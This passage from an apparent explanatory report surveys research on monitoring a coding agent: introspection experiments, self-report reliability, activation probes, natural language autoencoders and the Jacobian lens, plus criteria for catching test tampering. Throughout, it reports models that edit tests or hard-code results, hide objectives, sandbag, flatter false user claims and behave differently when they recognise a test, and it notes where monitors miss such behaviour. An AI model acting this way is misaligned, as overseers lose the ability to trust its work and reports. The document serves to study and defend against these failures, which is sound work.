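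In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the test easier to score. They marked ten positions in a fixed text, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They took the answer from the model's first output token, so it could not depend on anything the model had already written in its response.

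| Model | Test | Correct when injected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | Lindsey: detect and name the concept | about 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues: detect, with supporting document | 39.9% | 0.6% more than without the document |
| Qwen3-4B | Zou and colleagues: find the position | 54% | 11% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Zou and colleagues: find the position | 44% | 37% |
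| Gemma-3-12B | Zou and colleagues: find the position | 66% | 12% |

The tests differ too much for this to be a ranking. Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in preliminary trials. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Their figures are also averages over six ways of labelling the positions, and the labelling made a large difference. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, LLaMA reported an injection in 87% of the trials that had none.

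### Detecting an injection or just something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that these results are weaker than they look. Each trial in Lindsey's experiment contained either an injection or nothing, so "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. A model that responded only to its state being unusual would get the same score.

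The researchers added a third type of trial to separate the two. They left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it. This prompt might well make the model's state unusual, but it is not an injection, so a model that detects injections should not report one.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of hits. But they also reported injections in many trials that had only the odd prompt and no injection. When Singh and colleagues added a separate answer for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed the harder version.

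*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reached a compatible result by looking at which concepts models named. Two large open models could often tell that something had happened, but when they named the wrong concept, it was unrelated to the real one. The most common wrong guess for both was "apple". The paper compares this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which people detect a real signal that something is unusual but invent the explanation.

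Singh and colleagues' deeper objection is that a high score cannot establish that a model introspects. In their view, a model introspects only if it represents something about its own representations. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a layer grew too large. Its answers would be correct and would depend on the internal state, but few people would call this introspection.

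The researchers could not run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they do not conclude that models are incapable of introspection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) relays a point in favor of introspection, which is that the pattern for bread has no direct connection with the idea of having been injected, so a model must do more than name the concept to report an injection. Still, a monitor that used such reports would get a general signal of something odd, which an unusual prompt could trigger, and an unreliable explanation.

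### Questions that change the state

Many evaluations ask a model to rate itself numerically, for example on how confident or happy it is. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared these ratings with measurements from inside the network. They measured four states, which they called wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, using probes (small classifiers that detect a property from activations). Eight models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, each held 100 ten-turn conversations. After every turn, the researchers asked for a rating from 0 to 9 in a side branch, so the question did not affect the rest of the conversation.

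To be useful, a rating should track the model's state before the question. Over the ten turns, though, average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe scores fell. Even among the cases with a clear positive association between ratings and probe scores, the probe reading before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for a reading taken after the question, just as the model began its answer.

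Asking a model about its feelings changed its state, shifting the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from the same point in an ordinary turn. An unrelated question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as far. The ratings were also unspecific, because only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state had a rating more closely associated with the probe for the state being rated than with the probes for the other three.

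The ratings still drew on something internal. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. But the rating mainly reflected the network after the question had changed it. This is a more serious problem for a question like "how confident were you when you wrote that function?" than for one about a file edit, because the edit stays in the conversation whatever happens to the activations.

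### Evidence from inside the network

Zou and colleagues looked for the causes of models' reports about their internal states among the attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. In each of their three models, they found a group of 32 heads in the middle layers that affected whether the model reported an injection. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection made the models answer "none" more often. One or two other heads in a later layer helped select which position the model reported. When the researchers redirected these heads to a different position, that position became the most frequent answer.

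This is good evidence of grounding. Zou and colleagues also tested cruder explanations like those Singh and colleagues raise. With random patterns of the same size, the models found the position less often than chance, and their accuracy was also low when the concept's name was written into the text but not injected. The models were therefore doing more than reacting to any large disturbance or odd word.

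Part of the remaining dispute is about definitions. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the disturbance. Singh and colleagues require the model to represent its own representations. Under either definition, detecting a disturbance that a researcher injected into a chosen layer is very different from reporting why a coding agent edited a test.

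Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied preferences that models had picked up in training. They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might choose between washing machines according to hidden weights for noise, price and three other attributes. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state the weights, which the models had never seen written down.

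Early in training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model already chose well, with a correlation of 0.82 between the weights implied by its choices and the intended weights. The weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights. A model can therefore do a task well long before it can accurately describe how it does it. Models in the same family with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reported weights ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

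Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, each pair with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter. They estimated how much each component of a model contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two sets of estimates. The similarity averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. This offers a way to judge self-reports without reading them, but so far only for one narrow kind of preference and with full access to the network.

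### Whether the model knows more than an outsider

People can usually tell that they are hungry without watching their own behavior, but an observer would have to watch them to tell. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that others don't have. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) offers a "lightweight" definition of introspection that does not require privileged access. Under this definition, a model's self-report qualifies if it gives insight into the model's workings based on the model's internal activity at the time.

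Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too generous. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. They tested this with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. A model can report that its temperature is high after reading a wild passage it has written, which seems introspective, but another model given the same prompt and text could judge the temperature equally well.

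According to Singh and colleagues' summary, Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model with the same information about it. The model had acquired this ability through training for the purpose, and might have been simulating its own response and reading off the result. That would be acceptable for a monitor. The finding shows that some self-knowledge can go beyond what an outsider can infer, but Song and colleagues' result shows that nobody should assume it does in a particular case.

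A model's apparent advantage in answering questions about itself can also disappear under a better comparison. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input, before any layer had processed it, matched or beat the models. The company can make the same comparison by giving a second model the agent's transcript and asking whether the agent changed the tests.

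### What coding agents disclose by default

An agent might leave out accurate information that it has. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. One specification asked for a palindrome checker that ignored punctuation, but a test required the checker to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". No honest solution could pass every test, and the instructions banned editing the test file.

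Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in a combined 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. These three recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time. When the researchers had described workplace dilemmas to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked what it would do, it had never endorsed a shortcut, so those answers were also a poor guide to its behaviour. Some of the cheating may have been due to an unclear instruction, because there was none in 280 further attempts after the researchers added one sentence giving the specification priority.

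*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found more candour when it compared what 14 agent set-ups changed on disk with what they said. In 12 attempts, most never reported the job as done after taking a shortcut, and the worst did so twice. However, some agreed with false claims by the user. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash did this in all six replies where it was tested, which is a reason to avoid questions like "you didn't touch the tests, did you?"

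The original instructions matter too. *Truthgate* (2026) ran a small Qwen model on impossible repair jobs and logged every file it wrote. In one version, the instructions banned editing the tests and added "If the tests cannot all pass, say so". The model reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, it declared the job done in 4 of 12 runs, although it disclosed the problem in all four reports. With so few runs, this is only suggestive, but the sentence is easy to include.

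### Training models to report their own misconduct

Developers can also train for disclosure. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each, the model answered a high-school question correctly or incorrectly, the user asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The researchers then gave it much longer tasks with a second, hidden objective and an instruction to keep it confidential. In one task, the model had to arrange conference travel while booking only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more.

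They asked afterwards whether the model had a hidden objective and scored the answers by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The trained model scored 0.98 on average. The original model never admitted anything and scored 0. False confessions were rare, at 0 to 1%. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

Learning to admit mistakes on school questions carries over surprisingly far. This seems to depend on the model also learning to make the mistakes itself. When the researchers supplied the wrong answers and trained only the admissions, detection fell sharply on two tasks and the model revealed no details on any task.

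The method made the model more likely to disclose its hidden objectives, but the model still completed them about as often as before. It admitted what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded. Because the objective was in its instructions, the experiment was more a test of willingness to disclose than of self-knowledge. Li and colleagues warn that results may differ for objectives a model acquires in training, some of which it may be unable to put into words. Training also made the model less likely to follow the developer's instructions when they conflicted with the user's, from 72% of the time to 61%. The company could avoid this by leaving the working agent unchanged and having a trained copy answer questions about the transcript. In their tests, this was less effective but still far better than asking the original model.

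In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained one small set of additional weights that made each copy describe its own. They tested this tool on a benchmark of 56 models trained both to misbehave and to deny it. An automated investigator, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the behaviour 59% of the time with this tool and 53% of the time with the next-best one.

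One model they examined more closely had a habit of writing the expected test results into its code and presenting the code as a complete solution, which is almost exactly what the company fears. Under direct questioning, the model never admitted this. With the added weights, it described the habit in 22% of responses, and a model with a different hidden habit described its own in 26%. These rates fell to 8% and 10% when the habit had been present throughout the training of the added weights. The tool described deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models trained to underperform, but it also did so falsely in 15.8% of responses from models with other faults. An admission of this kind is a reason to inspect the model's work for a pattern, but it can't establish what happened in a particular job.

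### When to count the agent's answer

Comparing the test files already shows whether the agent changed them, so asking it "did you change the tests?" is useful mainly for checking whether it reports its actions accurately. If the agent denies a change that the files show, the monitor should flag the denial separately from the change itself.

If the monitor is going to use answers to questions the files cannot settle, such as whether a function only appears to work, a few conditions should hold:

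- The monitor asks after the job, in a separate branch of the conversation, with the same neutral wording each time.
- Engineers have measured how often this agent admits real departures and how often it confesses falsely, using jobs where they know the truth.
- The agent's answers are more accurate than those of a second model that reads the same transcript. Otherwise the company may as well ask the second model.
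- The monitor gives admissions and denials different weights, based on the measured rates.

The last condition makes a large difference when departures are rare. Suppose there are 1,000 departures in a day's 100,000 jobs, and the agent admits 27% of them (the disclosure rate from Ozer and Nti) and confesses falsely on 0.1% of acceptable jobs. It would make 369 confessions, of which 270 would be correct, so a confession raises the probability that a job contains a departure from 1% to 73%. A denial lowers it only to 0.73%, so it provides little information.

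Now suppose training raises admissions to 98% and false confessions to 1%. A denial becomes informative, because only 20 of 98,030 denials would be false. But engineers would have to check all 1,970 confessions, and 990 of those would be false. These figures assume that the trained honesty carries over to real repair work, which the company would need to test.

The question "Why did you change the test?" is harder to use. Suppose the agent answers that the billing rules had changed and the old expected value was out of date. An engineer can check the log to see whether the agent ever opened those rules. If it didn't, the engineer should disregard the explanation, however reasonable it sounds. If it did, the explanation is possible, but the agent may still have changed the value just to make the test pass.

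## Reading activations when the written reasoning leaves something out

If the log shows that the agent opened the billing rules, a reader still can't tell from any text whether it changed the test because of them. In the thyroid diagnoses, the traces left out another influence, the patient's sex. Someone with access to the activations can look for such influences there.

Reading activations may soon matter more. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's traces harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write down less of their reasoning, a monitor that reads only text has less to check.

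In a large model, the activation at one layer and one token is a list of several thousand numbers. A probe reduces the list to one score, a natural language autoencoder turns it into a few sentences, and the Jacobian lens turns it into a ranking of words.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*)

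Here *h* is the activation, *w* is a list with one weight for each number in *h*, *w*·*h* is the sum of each number times its weight, and *b* is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), maps any total *x* to a value between 0 and 1, and a total of zero gives 0.5.

To find the weights, engineers run the agent on jobs where they know what it did, save its activations at one layer, and label each set of activations as a departure or acceptable. The simplest way to get *w* is to average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other, much as researchers made the pattern for bread in the concept-injection experiments. Engineers can then choose *b* so that the point halfway between the two averages scores 0.5.

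Logistic regression is the usual alternative. It starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce this loss, summed over the examples:

loss = −[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)]

The label *y* is 1 for a departure and 0 for an acceptable repair, and *s* is the probe's score. A confident wrong score adds far more to the loss than an uncertain one. With thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples, the regression can separate the two groups by coincidence, so engineers usually penalise large weights and test the probe on jobs they didn't use to fit it.

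Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers, and the engineers had four labelled repairs:

| Repair | Programming language | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | Java | (3, 1, 0) | 0.99 |
| Departure | Python | (1, 3, 0) | 0.62 |
| Acceptable | Python | (0, 3, 1) | 0.08 |
| Acceptable | Java | (0, 1, 1) | 0.08 |

The departures average (2, 2, 0) and the acceptable repairs average (0, 2, 1), so *w* is (2, 0, −1). At the point halfway between these averages, (1, 2, 0.5), *w*·*h* is 1.5, so *b* is −1.5. For the Python departure, *w*·*h* is 2, adding *b* gives 0.5, and the score is 0.62. The second number in each activation depends on the programming language. Its weight is zero because each group contains one repair in each language.

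Suppose the engineers had taken all their departures from Python jobs and all their acceptable repairs from Java jobs, and the averages were (2, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The weights would be (2, 2, −1) and *b* would be −5.5. An acceptable Python repair at (0, 3, 1) would score 0.38, while a Java departure at (1, 1, 0) would score only 0.18. The probe would partly be detecting Python, yet it would look perfect on the examples used to fit it. In a real model with thousands of weights, this kind of accident can be hard to notice.

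### From token scores to a verdict

A probe scores every token, but the monitor has to return one verdict on the whole trace. Suppose the agent's decision to change the expected value takes up 40 consecutive tokens in a 20,000-token trace. Those tokens each score 0.95, and the rest score 0.05. The average is 0.052, compared with 0.050 for a trace with no departure, so averaging almost erases the signal.

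Taking the highest score has the opposite fault, because it flags too many acceptable traces. If one token in 10,000 gets a high score by chance, about 86% of acceptable traces of this length will contain at least one such token.

A compromise is to average over every stretch of 40 consecutive tokens and keep the highest average. The departure would then score 0.95, while a trace with one stray token would score about 0.07. Real traces would be harder to separate, because neighbouring tokens share a context and accidental high scores tend to come in runs. The length of the stretch also matters, because a decision that takes three tokens would barely raise an average over 40.

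### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

The company's criterion is close to a ban on what researchers call reward hacking, or scoring well on a task by cheating. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, built probes for reward hacking and describes them in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). It examined three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of the runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

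Those rates are based on a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include models that recognise an evaluation, reason about hidden tests, or copy a remembered solution when told to work one out. An agent can reason about hidden tests without altering any, so the company would have to check these labels before using them for its own criterion.

Goodfire found its signal by the subtraction described above, using simple synthetic examples of code. To interpret the signal, the researchers looked for the internet text that produced it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers designing processors to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another described a program meant to convert aerial photographs into street maps, which cheated by hiding information in the images. Since neither passage resembles the synthetic code, the signal seems to correspond to something more general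 than a style of programming.

In the passages used for this check, the model was reading about cheating by someone else. The signal might well appear, then, even when the coding agent is honestly repairing a program that an earlier programmer rigged to pass its tests. The acceptable examples used to fit a probe should therefore include jobs where the agent reads about a cheat, considers one and rejects it, or removes one.

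Goodfire reports that its probes catch hacks that language models reading the trace miss, and that the probes work well outside their training data. These results are the main reason to use a probe. But hacks were far more common in Goodfire's runs than departures are at the company. With 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, about 98% of flags would be correct if half the runs were departures, compared with 31% at the company's departure rate.

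A probe needs far less computation than a second model that reads the agent's text. A model with 30 billion parameters does roughly 60 billion arithmetic operations for each token it writes, and a second model of the same size needs about as many to read that token. If the activation has 5,000 numbers, the probe needs about 10,000 operations. The agent has already computed the activation, so the probe adds almost no overhead as long as it runs on the same machine and the activations don't have to be copied elsewhere.

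Goodfire considers it too slow and expensive to have a second language model judge outputs at scale. A developer can also use both methods, starting with an activation probe. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as layer 0 of its internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. If the coding company used a probe with 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate to choose which traces a language model reads, the model would read 2,880 traces a day instead of 100,000. It would not review the 100 departures that the probe missed, so high recall matters more than precision in a first layer of this kind.

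### Turning an activation into sentences

Someone has to decide in advance what a probe will look for. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, needs no labels of that kind. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from copies of the model under study:

1. They run ordinary text through an unchanged copy of the model and save the activation *h* at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network.
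2. A second copy, the verbalizer, receives *h* in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a short explanation of it.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one where *h* came from, reads the explanation and outputs a list of numbers, *ĥ*.
4. The training procedure measures the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*, and adjusts both copies to make it smaller.

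The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since the right answer, *h*, is known. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

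A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean every time scores 0. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their explanations carried enough information to remove 60 to 80% of the error from guessing the mean.

This procedure does not reward readable English. A copy that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense when given one, and in some early experiments the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be attending to at that point in the text. This training alone brought the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4. It may also have introduced a bias, because the verbalizer learned its style from one model's guesses about another.

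An explanation is more convincing if changing it changes what the model does. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a random odd number, along with a formula that rewarded even ones. It answered 42 and didn't mention the reward, although the NLA's explanations did. The researchers edited those explanations to say that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at a single token. This made odd answers more common, and it did so more than a random change of the same kind. That is good evidence that the explanations had picked up something that affected the choice. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

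### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs before releasing Opus 4.6, partly to find out whether the model recognised safety tests without writing that it did. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, the test results are misleading.

For each transcript, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses, obtained an explanation for each, and had a language model judge whether the explanation referred to being tested. They counted the transcript if at least one of the 50 judgements was positive. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%.

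On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repair problems, Anthropic reports signs that the model recognized it was being tested on 26% of problems. The figure was below 1% in ordinary claude.ai conversations from users who had allowed training on their data. Chat differs from a coding benchmark in other ways too, so internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, may be a fairer comparison. Two of 50 of those transcripts (4%) showed signs of recognition, and both were about designing evaluations. On a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the figure was 16%, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

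Nobody can observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check these readings directly. Instead, they varied conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the readings changed too. One check compared test transcripts with real use. In another, they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested, and the readings rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, the chemistry question "identify the unknown compound" became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The readings were equal or lower on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

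These checks support the direction of the readings but not their size. A figure of 26% does not mean the model believed it was being tested 26% of the time, and sampling a different number of tokens would have given a different figure. The method also missed some suspicion that the model put in writing. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA readings were lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it suspected a test. The 50 sampled tokens covered little of a response several thousand tokens long, and even the tokens right next to the written suspicion produced explanations that did not mention it.

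In another case from the audit, closer to that of the coding agent, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool replied, and they referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Using a different method, which traces how features inside the network influence one another, they also found that the model had computed its answer in advance and relied on it more than on the tool. A monitor that flagged the word "deception" wherever it appeared would have given a less accurate account of the model's behavior.

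### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's other recent tool, the Jacobian lens, returns single words. For every word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to write that word, immediately or later. A *Jacobian* is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes this table from a given layer to the last one, averages it over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*, and applies *J* to the activation *h*. The model's usual final step then converts *Jh* into a ranking of words. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" produces the pattern for "spider" partway through the network, and replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changes the answer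 from 8 to 6.

During its audit, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. "Manipulation" ranked highly while it typed the false values. When a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code began responding to ordinary coding requests, "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the ranking, which did not happen with an unmodified model. Anthropic also reports that "ERROR" appears when Claude reads code with a bug nobody has mentioned, so a word in the ranking may describe what the model is reading rather than what it is about to do.

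The lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved it by sorting activations into clusters and fitting a separate matrix to each. They largely discarded the clusters that gave poor results. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside researcher commissioned by Anthropic expects the original lens to be useful but limited. Its main use would be to suggest explanations of odd behaviour for auditors to test.

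### Why an accurate reconstruction can come with a false sentence

NLA explanations contain many false statements. For a couplet about a rabbit, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. The rate of such errors stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

Explanations can contain false claims because training rewards text that helps the reconstructor, and a false claim can help. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the explanation named a set of annals that the text did not mention. The name was wrong, but it still directed the reconstructor to Korean history, which probably helped. When the researchers deleted individual claims from explanations, losing a true claim harmed the reconstruction most on average, losing a false but related one harmed it less, and losing an unrelated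 one harmed it least. The pattern was too noisy to separate true claims from false ones in a single explanation.

The two copies might also have developed a private code, with wording that carried information a human reader would miss. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they seem to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the explanations.

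A reader can catch a false quotation by looking at the text, but has no such check for a claim that the agent intends to hide a failed repair, which is the kind of claim the company would want to use. The researchers trust broad themes over details, and trust a claim more when it recurs in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. Both habits come from errors about the text, so applying them to claims about the model's intentions assumes that errors about intentions follow the same pattern.

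The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could add its own inferences to what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this less likely than when someone questions the original model, because the verbalizer receives one activation instead of the whole conversation, and gets no question that could suggest an answer. A linear probe is less able to add inferences because it only computes a weighted sum, but for the same reason it can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

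An NLA can also miss things because of the layer it reads. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. AI auditors without access to the training data identified the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts when they had an NLA, and in under 3% when they had only other tools for reading activations. The NLA that worked read a layer just before the middle of the network. The output of another NLA, which read a layer two-thirds of the way through, mentioned some of the model's odd preferences but never the motive behind them.

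### Finding examples of what the monitor should catch

Probes don't make up sentences, but they need labeled examples, and nobody has examples of the most worrying departures. The company can reliably label altered tests by comparing files. But it has no record of whether the agent meant a fixed number as a cheat or a placeholder, so engineers would have to judge each case, and the probe would learn their mistakes too.

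Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tried to detect misconduct without using examples of it. The method summarises the path of a model's activations through a few broad states and learns how the model usually moves between them. Qu prepared a monitor on an early version of a coding model, without any reward hacks written by a model. After further training made hacking more common, the unchanged monitor detected it in the later version and located where it occurred. The path showed the model moving from working on the problem to reasoning about the exploit and then carrying it out. The result is encouraging for a company that cannot collect its own examples, though it concerns a kind of misconduct that researchers already knew to look for.

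### Cost and reliability in routine monitoring

In May 2026, Anthropic said NLAs take too much compute for large-scale monitoring of a model during training. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of one 20,000-token trace would mean generating ten million tokens. Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. The main phase for Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

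By December, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-standing aim of fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. Lindsey expects text-only monitoring to decline, and writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. He adds that investigators of real incidents need to know what a model was computing when it acted.

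NLAs do not seem reliable enough to be a company's main defence, given the false statements and the missed suspicions in the blackmail test. A main defence has to be dependable when it finds nothing, but an explanation that omits a motive is weak evidence that the motive was absent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

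### When to add an activation reader

A company that rents its agent's model can't add a probe itself, but it can ask the provider to. For a company that runs an open-weight model itself, whether to add a probe depends on the criterion. Comparing files already detects altered tests, so a probe would only add errors. A probe is better suited to checking the ban on code that only appears to work, because the agent can decide to return a fixed number in very few steps and without writing a reason.

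A probe's value depends on how many departures it catches that the trace reader misses. The company's existing monitor catches 900 of 1,000 departures a day and raises 1,980 false alarms, or about two for each departure caught. Suppose a probe found 40 of the remaining 100 and added 990 false alarms. Engineers would have to check 1,030 more repairs to find 40 more departures, or about 26 for each one. This could be worthwhile for software that controls medical equipment, but probably not for a billing program. If the probe found only departures that the trace reader had already flagged, it would add work without improving recall, even if it scored well on its own.

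NLAs make more sense for investigating flagged jobs than for screening all of them. At 50 activations per trace, explaining 100,000 jobs would take 2.5 billion tokens a day, which is more than the agent writes. Explaining only the 2,880 flagged jobs would take 72 million.

For the altered billing test, an engineer could request explanations for the tokens just before the edit. If the explanations for several neighbouring tokens refer to making the test pass and none refer to the billing rules, the agent's stated reasons become doubtful, and the engineer should look for the same pattern in its other repairs. If the explanations refer to neither, the engineer has learned very little.

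## Writing the reference criteria

An engineer who doubts the agent's account of the billing rules can check it against the log. A monitor that reads 100,000 jobs a day needs written criteria before the jobs start. So far the company has its one-sentence ban on altering tests and on code that only makes a program appear to work. The part about tests is nearly ready for use, but "appear to work" is still too vague because two readers could easily interpret it differently.

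### Five kinds of criteria

A criterion can specify the right result, forbid certain acts, set a standard for each step of the reasoning, lay down a plan, or describe normal work.

| Kind | Criterion for the coding agent | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | The repaired program gives the right output on tests the agent has not seen | Code that works only on the visible tests | A right result reached by a forbidden route |
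| Prohibition | The agent never edits an existing test file | The forbidden act, whatever the reason for it | Harmful acts that nobody listed |
| Standard for valid steps | Every statement in the trace about a file or a test result matches the log | Invented evidence | Anything unwritten, and honest statements of a bad plan |
| Approved plan | The agent finds the fault, reproduces it with a new test, edits the program and tests the repair, in that order | Skipped or reordered stages | Bad work done in the right order |
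| Statistical baseline | The trace is no longer than 99% of traces from a month of reviewed jobs | Odd behaviour that nobody foresaw | Departures that are common or look ordinary |

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, checked the same work against a known answer and a prohibition. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 programming problems, held back about 30% of each problem's test cases to serve as the known answer, and flagged every change to the test files as a breach of the prohibition. On the 145 problems with clear-cut answers, the hidden tests passed three Claude Code programs that didn't solve the problem in general, and failed a few programs written without cheating on exactly one test. In one run, Google's Gemini CLI changed the testing script but still submitted a correct program, so only the prohibition caught the change. The prohibition also raised false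 alarms when Gemini deleted test files after solving the problem correctly, which happened on 3.4% of the 145 problems, probably because it had learned in training to tidy up.

With a standard for valid steps, a monitor would catch the agent claiming that the billing rules had changed when it had never opened them. But a trace can describe a departure without stating anything false. For example, the agent might write that changing the expected value would make the test pass. That is true, so a monitor that looked only for errors would accept it.

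For plans, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how closely agents keep to the four stages in the table. They combined three fractions:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the planned stages that appear in the run. Order is the largest number of stages whose first appearances follow the planned sequence, divided by four. Fidelity drops below 1 when the run includes kinds of activity outside the plan. An agent that finds the fault, edits the program and submits it untested gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, so its compliance is 0.63.

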